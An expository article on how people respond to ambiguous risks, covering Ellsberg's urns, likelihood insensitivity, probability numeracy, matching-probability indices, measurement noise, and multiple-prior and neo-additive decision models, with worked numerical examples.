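# Do probability numeracy and likelihood insensitivity explain how people respond to ambiguous risks?

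## Ambiguous risks and the candidate explanations

Many decisions depend on events whose probability nobody knows. A family that owns a house beside a river has to decide whether to buy flood insurance, and how much to spend on barriers, without knowing the chance of a flood next year. Rainfall records and a flood map help, but the records may be short and new building upstream may have changed the river. Someone who bets on a fair die, by contrast, knows the exact chance of a six. Decision theorists call the die a case of risk, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities, and the flood a case of ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The distinction goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, according to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026).

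Expert advice does not always remove ambiguity. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, compared three situations in which a person faces a possible loss and hears from two advisers. In the river example, both advisers might put the chance of a flood at exactly 10%, so the family faces a risk with known odds. Both might instead say that the chance is between 5% and 15%. Or one might be certain that it is 5% and the other that it is 15%. The midpoint is 10% in all three cases, but the odds are ambiguous in the last two.

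People's choices change too little when an ambiguous event becomes more or less likely. This pattern, known as likelihood insensitivity, has puzzled economists, and it is much better established than its cause. A handbook chapter, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), reviewed work on the psychological mechanisms behind people's responses to ambiguity and found mixed results.

### Ellsberg's choice

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice, a person who faces unknown odds acts as if each event had one definite probability, so ambiguity reduces to risk. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) challenged this with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people Ellsberg asked preferred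 the known urn both when they had to bet on red and when they had to bet on black.

No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn must think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown one, and the preference over black implies the same about black. But the unknown urn contains only red and black, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Savage's own choices violated the theory when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. Ellsberg proposed that many people don't actually expect the worst, but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

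This general preference for known over unknown odds is ambiguity aversion, and the two-urn choice is a good way to detect it. The experiment cannot measure sensitivity to likelihood, because every bet in it has the same likelihood, one half. That is the natural estimate even for the unknown urn, since nothing distinguishes red from black.

Suppose two people both find a bet on the unknown urn exactly as good as a known 45% chance of the prize. They look equally, and mildly, averse to ambiguity. But one might take five percentage points off every ambiguous chance, so that 10% becomes 5% and 90% becomes 85%, while the other might treat an ambiguous 10% as 29% and an ambiguous 90% as 61%. The second person is much less sensitive to differences in likelihood, and Ellsberg's urns would not reveal this.

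### A flat response to likelihood

Detecting likelihood insensitivity requires events of different likelihood, such as draws from an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. By the same symmetry, a bet on one colour has an estimated chance of 10%, and a bet that wins on any colour except one has an estimated chance of 90%. An insensitive person might, for example, value a bet on an event of probability *p* as if its chance were 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

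| Estimated chance of the event | Known chance that the person finds equally good | Choice between the ambiguous bet and a known bet with the estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | Ambiguous bet |
| 30% | 42% | Ambiguous bet |
| 50% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 70% | 58% | Known bet |
| 90% | 66% | Known bet |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the estimated chance rises by 80 points but the person's valuation rises by only 32. Because the valuation rises so slowly, this person seeks ambiguity when the event is unlikely and avoids it when the event is likely. They choose the ambiguous bet that they estimate at 10% over a known 20% chance, even though they think the known bet is twice as likely to win. They also choose a known 70% chance over the ambiguous bet that they estimate at 90%. They are indifferent between Ellsberg's urns, so that choice alone would wrongly suggest that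 ambiguity does not affect them.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) point out in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* that Ellsberg predicted in 1962 that people would seek ambiguity when events are unlikely. They describe insensitivity as a pull of all likelihoods toward 50-50. Aversion and insensitivity can occur together. For example, a person who values bets at 0.25 + 0.4*p* responds as weakly to changes in likelihood as the person in the table but values every bet less, and switches from seeking to avoiding ambiguity at about 42% instead of 50%.

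Losses reverse the preferences. If the family by the river treats a vague 10% chance of flooding as 34%, it will prefer a known 10% chance, which is ambiguity aversion. If it treats a vague 90% chance as 66%, it will prefer the vague risk to a known 90% chance, which is ambiguity seeking. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) found this fourfold pattern in experiments with bets on stock indices: people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. A flat response to likelihood yields all four preferences without any change in the person's taste for ambiguity.

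Likelihood insensitivity also distorts how people value precautions. If a barrier cuts the chance of a flood by ten percentage points, from 30% to 20%, the reduction feels like only four points (42% to 38%) to someone with the valuations in the table. Removing the last 10% feels like a reduction of 34 points, because even an insensitive person recognises that an impossible flood will not happen. Such a person will spend too little on partial protection and too much on complete protection.

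The middle column of the table compares ambiguous bets with bets that have known chances, because people misjudge known probabilities too, often treating a stated 10% as more than it is. The comparison removes that error and leaves only the insensitivity that ambiguity adds, known as ambiguity-generated insensitivity.

### Probability numeracy

*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) treats aversion as the motivational part of a person's attitude to ambiguity and insensitivity as the cognitive part. On this account, an insensitive person "takes ambiguous events (too much) as one blur". If insensitivity is a problem of understanding, poor skill with probabilities is an obvious candidate explanation.

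Researchers call that skill probability numeracy. Hertwig, Zangerl and colleagues (2008), in *The Public's Probabilistic Numeracy*, define it as knowledge of the basic concepts and rules of probability and the ability to do the necessary calculations. Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder (2018), in *Measuring Probability Numeracy*, also include practical use, defining it as the ability to think in probabilistic terms and apply probabilities well in everyday life. Their four-question test takes about 90 seconds.

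The numeracy questions are short. Hertwig and colleagues asked for the probability that two tossed coins both land heads and offered 25%, 35% and 50% as answers (25% is right). They also asked for the chance of *not* rolling a three with an ordinary die, which is five in six. *The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)* includes a harder question: if rain on any April day is twice as likely as no rain, on how many of the 30 days should one expect rain? To get the answer, 20, a person has to turn "twice as likely" into two chances out of three.

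Such questions may not test everything that matters outside a classroom. Hertwig and colleagues gave 1,000 Swiss residents four problems about coins, dice and balls and two set in something like real life. One of the real-life problems asked whether a hospital with about 50 births a day or one with about 10 has more days on which boys outnumber girls. The answer is the larger hospital, because an exact tie is rarer among 50 births than among 10. Most people reasoned correctly about the coins and dice but failed on the real-life problems, and more educated people did better only on the coins and dice. The problems themselves may explain part of this gap. The other real-life problem asked whether a woman whose description suggests a feminist is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and psychologists still dispute whether the popular second answer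 is simply an error. Even so, a good score on coin problems is weak evidence that a person will reason well about a risk such as a flood.

General numeracy, financial literacy and confidence with numbers are easy to confuse with probability numeracy. General numeracy is the broader ability to understand and use numbers, including arithmetic and fractions unrelated to chance. Financial literacy is knowledge of topics such as interest, inflation and spreading investments, and a person may know why a fund holds many shares and still get the coin question wrong. Surveys measure confidence with numbers by asking people to rate their own ability with fractions or percentages. Reyna and Brainerd, in *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making*, note that such ratings correlate only moderately with test scores and that people of low ability tend to overrate themselves.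 They conclude that self-rated skill is not a form of numeracy. Confidence could also affect bets directly if people who feel competent are more willing to bet on vague odds. A study that replaces the test with a self-rating may therefore measure the wrong thing.

### When insensitivity explains something

Likelihood insensitivity explains very little on its own about why people overvalue ambiguous long shots, because researchers compute it from the valuations it is supposed to explain. If someone values a 10% event at 34% and a 90% event at 66%, the slope between those two answers is 0.4. That low slope summarizes the answers, so citing it as the reason for them is circular.

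The claim is more informative if it predicts something that was not used in the calculation. A straight line through the answers at 10% and 90% implies that the person will value a 70% event at 58%. If the person then says 75%, the line was wrong. A tougher test is to measure insensitivity on one source of uncertainty, meaning a group of events that the same process produces, and use it to predict choices about another. Dimmock and colleagues did something similar when they related insensitivity on coloured urns to whether people owned stocks. Even a successful prediction would not show what the urn answers and the portfolios have in common.

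The other way to avoid circularity is to find what causes the insensitivity. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that time pressure made people more insensitive to likelihood but no more averse to ambiguity. This does more than rename the insensitivity, because it identifies a condition that increases it. It doesn't establish why, since people under time pressure might find the odds vaguer, make more mistakes, or fall back on fifty-fifty.

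### Four candidate causes

Researchers have proposed four main causes: perceived vagueness in the odds, noise in people's answers, low probability numeracy, and a lasting attitude toward the unknown. Each can produce the valuations in the table, 34% for a 10% event and 66% for a 90% event, so those valuations alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

Perceived ambiguity is how far a person is from holding one definite probability. Someone might think that the chance of a 10% event is anywhere from 4% to 64%, and that the chance of a 90% event is anywhere from 36% to 96%. The midpoints are 34% and 66%. If perceived ambiguity causes likelihood insensitivity, the same person should respond more strongly to differences in likelihood after learning more about the odds. But even then, the change in choices can have more than one source. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) describes this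 problem for a related finding, that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. The odds may seem clearer to them, or they may mind the vagueness less, or both.

Decision noise is the random part of a person's answers. Someone who answers accurately 40% of the time, and otherwise names a percentage between 0 and 100 at random, gives answers that average 0.4*p* + 0.6 × 0.5, which is 0.3 + 0.4*p* again, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. Two findings would support this explanation: that people who answer a repeated question inconsistently are also the ones with flat responses, and that the flatness shrinks once the analysis allows for random error. Cognitive uncertainty, which is people's own doubt about whether they have answered well, is a related explanation.

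Low numeracy could lead people to start from a crude estimate. A person who cannot turn "one colour in ten" into a number may begin at fifty-fifty and move only 40% of the way toward the right figure, which again gives 34%. But poor skill with probabilities should make people less sensitive to known chances as well as unknown ones, and the comparison with known chances cancels any effect common to both. Low numeracy therefore explains ambiguity-generated insensitivity only if it reduces sensitivity more when the odds are unknown. Evidence for this would be that less numerate people show flatter responses to ambiguity, measured against known odds, than equally educated people with better numeracy scores, or that training in probability makes responses steeper.

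Researchers can test the effects of numeracy by training it. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, gave randomly chosen participants six sessions of practice in estimating sums or differences. Their numeracy scores rose relative to a group that trained spatial memory, and their judgments of risks such as theft became more consistent with one another. The experiment included no ambiguous bets, so it bears only indirectly on likelihood insensitivity, and fewer than half of the 851 eligible recruits finished it.

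A lasting attitude would be a tendency to treat unknown odds in the same way across situations. Evidence for it would be that the same people's responses were similarly insensitive to likelihood months apart and for unrelated events, such as the weather and a stock index, after researchers had controlled for vagueness, noise and numeracy. Without those controls, stability is weak evidence, because an adult's skill with probabilities is also fairly stable and could produce the same pattern.

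## How likelihood insensitivity is measured

To measure how strongly someone responds to likelihood, a researcher needs to know how likely the person thinks each event is. With Ellsberg's urns, the symmetry between colours lets the researcher assume that people find them equally likely, but share prices and the weather have no such symmetry. Someone who would rather bet on the price of copper rising tomorrow than on a coin toss may like ambiguity, or may simply think a rise is more likely than not. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided having to measure beliefs by combining events so that the beliefs cancel out.

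### Matching probabilities

The method relies on matching probabilities. A person's matching probability for an event is the probability at which they are indifferent between winning a prize with that known chance and winning the same prize if the event happens. In the experiment described in an earlier version of the paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), students could win €20 if the AEX, the Amsterdam stock index, moved in a particular way during the roughly 25-minute session. The alternative was a known chance of winning €20, which the experimenters settled with dice.

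In a choice list, a person repeatedly chooses between the same bet on the index and a known chance of winning, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Almost everyone takes the index bet when the known chance is tiny and switches to the known chance before it reaches 100%. If someone prefers the index bet to a 35% chance but prefers a 40% chance to the index bet, the researchers record the midpoint, 37.5%, as the matching probability.

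### Six events and two indices

The method starts with three events, exactly one of which must happen. In the experiment the index could fall by more than 0.2%, stay within 0.2% of its starting level, or rise by more than 0.2%. Joining these single events in pairs gives three combined events, such as "falls by more than 0.2% or stays within 0.2%". Each of the six events gets its own choice list, so each person provides six matching probabilities. Let *ms* be the average for the single events and *mc* the average for the combined ones. The two indices are

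*a* = 3(1/3 − (*mc* − *ms*))

*b* = 1 − *mc* − *ms*

Index *a* measures ambiguity-generated insensitivity and index *b* measures ambiguity aversion. A neutral person treats their own beliefs like known probabilities. Their beliefs about the three single events add up to 1, so *ms* is 1/3. Each single event is part of two combined events, so their beliefs about the combined events add up to 2 and *mc* is 2/3. Both indices are therefore zero, whatever the person believes about the stock market. Index *a* reaches 1 when someone values the combined events no more than the single ones. Index *b* runs from −1, when every matching probability is 100%, to 1, when every one is 0%.

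Beliefs also cancel out for people who are not neutral. The two people in the table disagree about the market but respond to likelihood in the same way. Each values a bet on an event of probability *p* as if its chance were 0.16 + 0.6*p*.

| Event | First person's belief | Matching probability | Second person's belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 20% | 28% | 10% | 22% |
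| Stays | 50% | 46% | 60% | 52% |
| Rises | 30% | 34% | 30% | 34% |
| Falls or stays | 70% | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Falls or rises | 50% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| Stays or rises | 80% | 64% | 90% | 70% |

Both people have the same averages, *ms* = 0.36 and *mc* = 0.56, so *a* = 3(1/3 − (0.56 − 0.36)) = 0.40 and *b* = 1 − 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.08. The averages match even though the two people's beliefs differ, because any probability taken away from "falls" has to go to "stays" or "rises", and each of the three outcomes appears as often as the others among the single events and among the combined ones.

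An *a* of 0.40 means that when a person's subjective probability of an event rises by ten percentage points, its matching probability rises by only six. A *b* of 0.08 means that the six matching probabilities average 46%, since *b* is twice the four-point shortfall from the neutral 50%. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) does not double the shortfall, so its aversion figures are half the size of *b*. Both people in the table seek ambiguity for events they think less than 40% likely and avoid it for more likely events.

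Index *b* needs only an event and its opposite, because an ambiguity-neutral person's matching probabilities for the two would add up to 1. Two events are not enough for *a*. If someone's matching probabilities are 45% for a rise and 51% for no rise, the gap might be small because the person responds weakly to likelihood or because they think the two events are about equally likely. With three events, the average probability of the combined events must exceed that of the single events by exactly one third.

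The cancelling is exact if the person's responses lie on a straight line, and otherwise approximate. Baillon, Huang and colleagues fitted a line to each person's answers in their own data, and the resulting figure was identical to *a* in 91% of cases. The largest difference, 0.27, came from a student whose answers were very erratic.

### What the comparison with known chances removes

Dimmock and colleagues proved that a matching probability doesn't depend on how much a person values extra money or on how they treat probabilities in general. Both would affect the answer if researchers instead asked how much cash a bet is worth to the person.

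The proof is short. In the models it covers, people value a bet that pays a prize or nothing by multiplying the utility of the prize, U, by a decision weight. For a known chance *m* the weight is w(*m*), where w is the person's weighting of known probabilities. For an ambiguous event the weight is wₛ(*p*), where *p* is the person's belief and wₛ is the weighting they apply to that source of uncertainty. At the matching probability the two bets are equally good:

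wₛ(*p*) × U = w(*m*) × U

The utility of the prize is on both sides and cancels, leaving wₛ(*p*) = w(*m*), so *m* is the known chance that a person weights the same as the event. Suppose a person thinks an event is 50% likely and gives it a weight of 0.37, the same weight they give a known 40% chance. Their matching probability is 40%. The ten-point gap between 50% and 40% is due to ambiguity. The three-point gap between 40% and 0.37 comes from how this person treats known odds and does not affect the measurement.

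The theorem covers several of the best-known models of choice under ambiguity, including prospect theory, but not every model. In the smooth ambiguity model, for instance, the matching probability can change with the size of the prize, so researchers have to keep the prize fixed for the indices to be comparable.

The theorem also doesn't explain why wₛ and w differ. An attitude toward the unknown would make them differ, but so would low skill or inattention that affects the uncertain event more than the known chance. The uncertain side of a choice list is also harder to understand. The known side gives a number, such as 40%, while the uncertain side may read "the AEX either decreases by less than 0.2% or increases", and the reader has to work out which outcomes count and add up their chances.

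Someone with no feelings about ambiguity can still look strongly insensitive and averse to ambiguity if they are bad at combining chances. Suppose they think the three single events are equally likely and give each a matching probability of 33%, but give each pair of events 45% instead of 67%. Their *ms* is 0.33 and their *mc* is 0.45, which gives *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.22. Baillon, Huang and colleagues explain their time-pressure result in a similar way, arguing that haste damaged people's understanding of uncertain events more than their understanding of known chances.

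### Random answers

Careless answers are a more serious problem, because the theorem applies only if the person really is indifferent at the recorded chance. Consider a neutral person who answers 60% of the questions properly and picks a switching point at random in the other 40%. Random switching points average 50%. This person's averages are therefore

*ms* = 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.40

*mc* = 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60

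The gap is 0.20, so *a* = 0.40, the same as for the two people in the table, and *b* = 0. A *b* of zero doesn't show that the person was careless, since an attentive person who values every bet at 0.2 + 0.6*p* also has averages of 0.40 and 0.60.

More generally, if someone answers a share *r* of the questions at random, the measured *a* is on average *r* + (1 − *r*) times the true *a*, and the measured *b* is (1 − *r*) times the true *b*. Random answers therefore inflate measured insensitivity and shrink measured aversion. For example, someone with a true *a* of 0.25 who guesses a fifth of the time would have a measured *a* of 0.40 on average. If people with poor probability skills guess more often, low numeracy will go with high measured *a* in a survey, even if numeracy has no effect on how people feel about unknown odds.

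Other errors do less harm to averages. If people's answers scatter evenly around the right ones, the errors cancel out over many people and leave the average *a* unchanged. But one individual's *a* becomes very unreliable, because the formula multiplies the difference between two averages by three. If each of the six answers has an independent error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the resulting error in *a* has a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with about 0.08 for *b*. It is therefore hard to distinguish a person with an *a* of 0.4 from one with an *a* of 0.2 using a single set of six questions. In field data from 295 investors, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Online Appendix for Ambiguity Attitudes for Real-World Sources*, attributed 47% of the variation in *a* to error, compared with 25% for *b*, even after dropping every value of *a*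 outside the range from 0 to 1.

### Telling noise from a steady response

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice. An attentive person who values bets at 0.2 + 0.6*p* and thinks an event is one third likely will give a matching probability of 40% both times. The neutral person who guesses on 40% of questions will give two answers more than ten percentage points apart about half the time.

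Repeated measurements have to be compared person by person to detect guessing. Baillon, Huang and colleagues repeated two of the six events in each part of their experiment and tested whether the average answer had changed. It changed for only one event, by four points, among students under time pressure. This suggests that learning and fatigue had little effect, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because random answers would have the same average both times. Better evidence against guessing is that students' *a* in one part of the experiment correlated at 0.70 or more with their *a* in the next part, which used different events.

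Dimmock and colleagues used another kind of repetition in their survey. After finding a person's matching probability for the two-colour urn, they asked again with the known chance raised by 20%, and then with it lowered by 20%. About 20% of people still preferred the unknown urn after the known chance rose, and 34% still preferred the known urn after its chance fell. Both responses contradict the person's earlier answers, although a programming error that made some of the new choices too similar to the old ones accounts for part of the inconsistency. They also cite a laboratory study in which students reversed 29% of choices that came up twice within ten minutes.

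Researchers can check the same answers for set-monotonicity violations. "Falls or stays" includes every case in which the index falls, so a bet on it can't be worse than a bet on "falls" alone. A person whose matching probability is higher for "falls" has committed a violation. The six events allow six such comparisons. Someone who steadily values bets at 0.2 + 0.6*p* is insensitive to likelihood but will never commit a violation. The neutral person who guesses 40% of the time, and who thinks the three single events equally likely, will commit one in about 24% of comparisons.

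In the first part of the 2016 experiment, students who were not under time pressure violated set-monotonicity an average of 0.36 times in six comparisons, or 6% of the time. Guessing on about one question in ten would produce that rate and add about 0.10 to *a*, which was about 0.15 in this group. This rough calculation attributes every violation to guessing, but it shows that even modest noise could account for much of a small *a*. In the Dutch panel that von Gaudecker and colleagues studied, the rate was 14%, and in each wave 55% of people committed at least one violation.

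In the same data, violations were most common when people thought that the narrower event had happened almost as often in the past as the wider one. The violation rate was 10% when the average judged frequencies were 22% and 69%, and 24% when they were 47% and 69%. Pure guessing would raise the rate by about half at most between these two cases. Small slips explain the increase better, since a slip of a few points can reverse the order of two events that seem about equally likely.

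For this reason von Gaudecker and colleagues added an error term to their model. They treat a matching probability as the sum of a systematic part, which lies on a straight line like the ones above, and a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. They then find the line, the beliefs and the size of the error that make a person's answers most probable. Violations can only come from the error, because the systematic part can't slope downward. One wave gives only seven answers per person, from which they have to estimate six quantities: two for the line, three for the beliefs and one for the error. Combining a person's answers from several waves therefore makes the estimates much more precise.

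The error term does not fully solve the problem of random answers, because it assumes errors that average zero, whereas guessing moves the average answer toward 50%. When a person's answers respect set-monotonicity, the model gives nearly the same insensitivity as index *a*. If it were fitted to the neutral person who guesses 40% of the time, it would probably still show substantial insensitivity, along with a large error. Researchers could take the large error as a sign not to trust the insensitivity estimate. Von Gaudecker and colleagues put a fifth of their panel in a high-noise group and conclude that this group's choices reveal little about ambiguity attitudes. A model with a separate chance of answering at random would handle such people better.

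Researchers also use repeated measures to correct for measurement error when they relate *a* to other variables, such as numeracy scores or *a* measured a year later. If half of the variation in measured *a* is error, a regression on *a* will find only half of the true effect. When two measurements of *a* have unrelated errors, the variation they share reflects real differences between people, and researchers can use it to scale the estimate back up. Henkel (2023) designed an experiment for this purpose in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*. Participants bet on temperature changes from one day to the next, and Henkel divided these changes into three events in two ways to get two measurements of the same attitude. "No noticeable change" meant −1.8 to 1.8 degrees Celsius in one version and −1 to 1.5 degrees in the other.

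This correction assumes that errors are unrelated from one measurement to the next. A person who guesses 40% of the time today and 40% of the time next year has an average *a* of 0.40 on both occasions. The correction treats this inflated score as a real and very stable attitude. Researchers who find that *a* is stable after this correction still need to check how much each person's individual answers scatter.

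Some researchers exclude the participants with the most erratic answers. Henkel excluded nine of 126 because their *a* was above 1 in more than one part of the experiment, meaning that they valued single events more than combined ones on average. Dropping negative values of *a* as well, as Anantanasuwong and colleagues did in some analyses, is riskier. If a neutral person's answers scatter evenly, about half of their scores will be below zero, and removing those scores leaves only the errors that look like insensitivity.

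These checks would not catch someone who answers 50% to everything. That person is consistent, never violates set-monotonicity and has no measurable error, yet their *a* is 1. The checks would also miss someone with poor probability skills who always starts from 50% and moves only part of the way toward the right figure. Repeating questions can distinguish a steady response from a noisy one, but it can't show whether a steady response comes from low skill, perceived ambiguity or a lasting attitude.

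### Which events the method can handle

The method requires that for every event, there is a known chance of winning the prize that the person finds exactly as good as betting on the event. It also requires that people's preferences are complete and consistent, and that they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Their beliefs must also stay the same while they fill in the six lists. If news changes those beliefs between the list for "falls" and the list for "falls or stays", they no longer cancel.

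The events should not be close to impossible or close to certain, because the straight line describes responses to events of moderate likelihood. Even a very insensitive person gives an impossible event a matching probability of zero. Suppose a person values ordinary bets at 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so that their *a* should be 0.60, and thinks that a fall is impossible and that the index is equally likely to stay or rise. Their matching probabilities are 0%, 50% and 50% for the single events, and 50%, 50% and 100% for the combined ones. That gives *ms* = 1/3 and *mc* = 2/3, so *a* = 0, which wrongly indicates perfect sensitivity.

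In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues recommend using events whose probability a person would put between 5% and 95%. Researchers do not know the person's beliefs in advance, so they have to choose events using past frequencies or a pilot study. Results from moderately likely events do not carry over to rare ones. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) ran an Ellsberg-like experiment with very unlikely events and found that people overweighted them, more strongly when an event stood alone than when it was part of a larger one.

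The choice of events can affect the indices even when none of the events is extreme. *Belief hedges* gives the example of an urn with 90 numbered balls, of which the first 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the three events are red, odd-numbered but not red, and even-numbered but not red, each has a known chance of one third, and the indices will show no ambiguity attitudes. If the events are red, black and yellow, the same person may look averse and insensitive. Because the indices describe a person's response to one set of events, a general claim about the person needs several sets.

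### Objections to choice lists

People tend to switch near the middle of a choice list, whatever the question. In a list that rises in equal steps from 0% to 100%, as Henkel's did, the middle is 50%, so this habit increases *a*. Baillon, Huang and colleagues spaced their lists unevenly, putting the middle row near 33% for single events and near 67% for combined ones. They reasoned that any insensitivity they found would be more convincing because the habit now pushed *a* toward 0. But inattention is then easier to mistake for perfect neutrality, since someone who always switches in the middle would have an *a* of 0 on these lists, compared with 1 on an equally spaced list.

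Experimenters usually pay for one randomly chosen row, hoping that people will treat each row as if it were the only one. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, found that people did not do this when they saw all the rows in a standard list, but did when the rows appeared in random order on separate screens. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list. The distortion may be different in matching lists, because their experiment concerned risk and most rows of a matching list compare one uncertain bet with another.

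Random payment also allows people to hedge. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could bet on "rises" in one list and on "falls or stays" in another. If both bets are equally likely to count, the chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the index does. People who realize this will look less averse to ambiguity than they are. To discourage hedging, von Gaudecker and colleagues had each participant draw the question that would count before answering any of them, and displayed the drawn question as a meaningless string of characters.

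Some people switch back and forth several times in one list, so no single matching probability can describe their choices. Bruner (2007), in *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, reduced this by stressing in the instructions that only one decision would determine earnings. The share of people who switched repeatedly was 2.3% instead of 13.3% with one type of list, and 6.7% instead of 25.8% with another. Many experiments now prevent repeated switching with software that fills in the rest of the list after one click, but this also hides a sign of confusion. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, a study of how people value goods, treats repeated switching and never switching as evidence of high error rates. It addresses this error by randomising how the questions appear and estimating it with a statistical model.

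The main alternative is to ask for one choice at a time and adjust the known chance after each answer. Dimmock and colleagues did this with up to six rounds per event, and von Gaudecker and colleagues with three or four. Each question is easier than a list, which helps people who are not used to probabilities. But each question depends on the earlier answers. Someone who carelessly chooses the known 50% chance in the first round will then see only lower known chances, so their matching probability will end up below 50% even if they answer every later question carefully.

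## Decision models that produce likelihood insensitivity

Index *a* measures how weakly a person responds to likelihood but does not identify the cause, and economists have built several models that offer different explanations. In some, the person's beliefs are vague. In others, the beliefs are precise, but the person gives them distorted weight or miscalculates a chance that depends on another chance. Whether and how numeracy can matter depends on the model.

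Our test case is the person from the previous section who values a bet on an event of probability *p* as if its chance were 0.16 + 0.6*p*. Their matching probabilities for events with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are 0.36 and 0.56, which give an *a* of 0.40 and a *b* of 0.08.

### Sets of probabilities

In some models, a person considers a set of probabilities for an event instead of just one. A popular version starts from a best guess that the person only partly trusts. They mix it with each other possible distribution in turn, giving that distribution a weight of *e*. Suppose their best guess is that the stock index has a 1/3 chance of falling, and *e* is 0.4. If the other distribution rules out a fall, the mixed probability is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20. If the other distribution makes a fall certain, the mixed probability is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. So the person considers every probability from 20%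 to 60%.

For an event with a best-guess probability of *p*, the range runs from (1 − *e*)*p* to (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*. The person still has to turn that range into a choice. In the α-maxmin model they average the worst and best cases, with a weight of *k* on the worst. This *k* measures pessimism: at 1 the person looks only at the worst case, and at 0 only at the best. A known chance has no range, so the matching probability is the average itself:

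*m* = *k*(1 − *e*)*p* + (1 − *k*)[(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*] = (1 − *e*)*p* + (1 − *k*)*e*

With *e* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.6, the matching probability is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 for an event of probability 1/3 and 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 for an event of probability 2/3, as in the test case.

The indices follow in two lines. The term (1 − *k*)*e* is the same for every event, so it drops out of the gap between the combined and the single events, which is (1 − *e*)/3:

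*a* = 3(1/3 − (1 − *e*)/3) = *e*

*b* = 1 − (1 − *e*) − 2(1 − *k*)*e* = (2*k* − 1)*e*

Index *a* therefore equals the weight the person gives to distributions other than their best guess. Index *b* is that weight multiplied by a measure of pessimism.

The response flattens because the range of probabilities is lopsided. Around a best guess of 1/3, it extends 13 points down and 27 points up, so its centre is closer to 50% than the guess is. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, explain why a lopsided range is natural for an urn with 100 balls of ten colours. The best guess is ten winning balls, but the true number could be up to 90 higher and at most ten lower.

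Without this lopsidedness, vagueness would not produce insensitivity. If the range extended equally far above and below the best guess and had the same width for every event, every matching probability would shift by the same number of points, so *a* would be zero. The survey data that Dimmock and colleagues collected from about 3,000 Americans are inconsistent with symmetric ranges.

For a single representative American, they estimated *e* at 0.40 and *k* at 0.56. The formula then gives matching probabilities of 23.6%, 47.6% and 71.6% for events with estimated chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, close to the actual averages of 24.1%, 48.2% and 71.0%. However, fitting two parameters to three averages is not a severe test. The data are strong evidence against the better-known model in which people consider only the worst case (*k* = 1). Such people would have a matching probability of 6% for the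 10% event, so they would always choose a known 10% chance over the ambiguous box, but 60% of respondents preferred the box.

Economists usually read *e* as perceived ambiguity and *k* as attitude. Another version of the model, which Baillon and colleagues discuss in *Belief hedges*, makes this reading of *e* more intuitive. Suppose a person is sure only that the index has at least a 10% chance of falling, at least a 20% chance of staying the same and at least a 30% chance of rising. These minimums add up to 60%, which leaves 40% unassigned, so the person's *a* is 0.40.

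This reading fails when *a* is negative or above 1, because the share a person leaves open must lie between 0 and 1. Such values are common in practice. Anantanasuwong and colleagues dropped 386 of their 1,180 measurements because they fell outside this range.

The model has no parameter for numeracy, which could raise or lower *e*. People who are good with probabilities might learn more from past prices and narrow the range, but they might also see more clearly that they have been told nothing about the urn and widen it. In the American survey, college-educated people perceived more ambiguity than others. Among the investors that Anantanasuwong and colleagues studied, more education went with a lower *a*. Education is only a rough proxy for numeracy, so neither result settles how numeracy affects *e*.

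### Weights on the best and worst outcomes

The same straight line can arise without any claim about beliefs. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, proposed that people have an ordinary probability for each event but give extra weight to the best and worst things that could happen. If *h* is the extra weight on the best outcome and *f* the extra weight on the worst, a person values a prospect at

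*f* × worst outcome + *h* × best outcome + (1 − *f* − *h*) × expected value

For a bet that pays a prize or nothing, the weight on winning is *h* + (1 − *f* − *h*)*p*, as long as the event is neither impossible nor certain. This function is called neo-additive, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive". If the person values known chances accurately, *a* = *f* + *h* and *b* = *f* − *h*. Setting *h* to 0.16 and *f* to 0.24 reproduces the test case.

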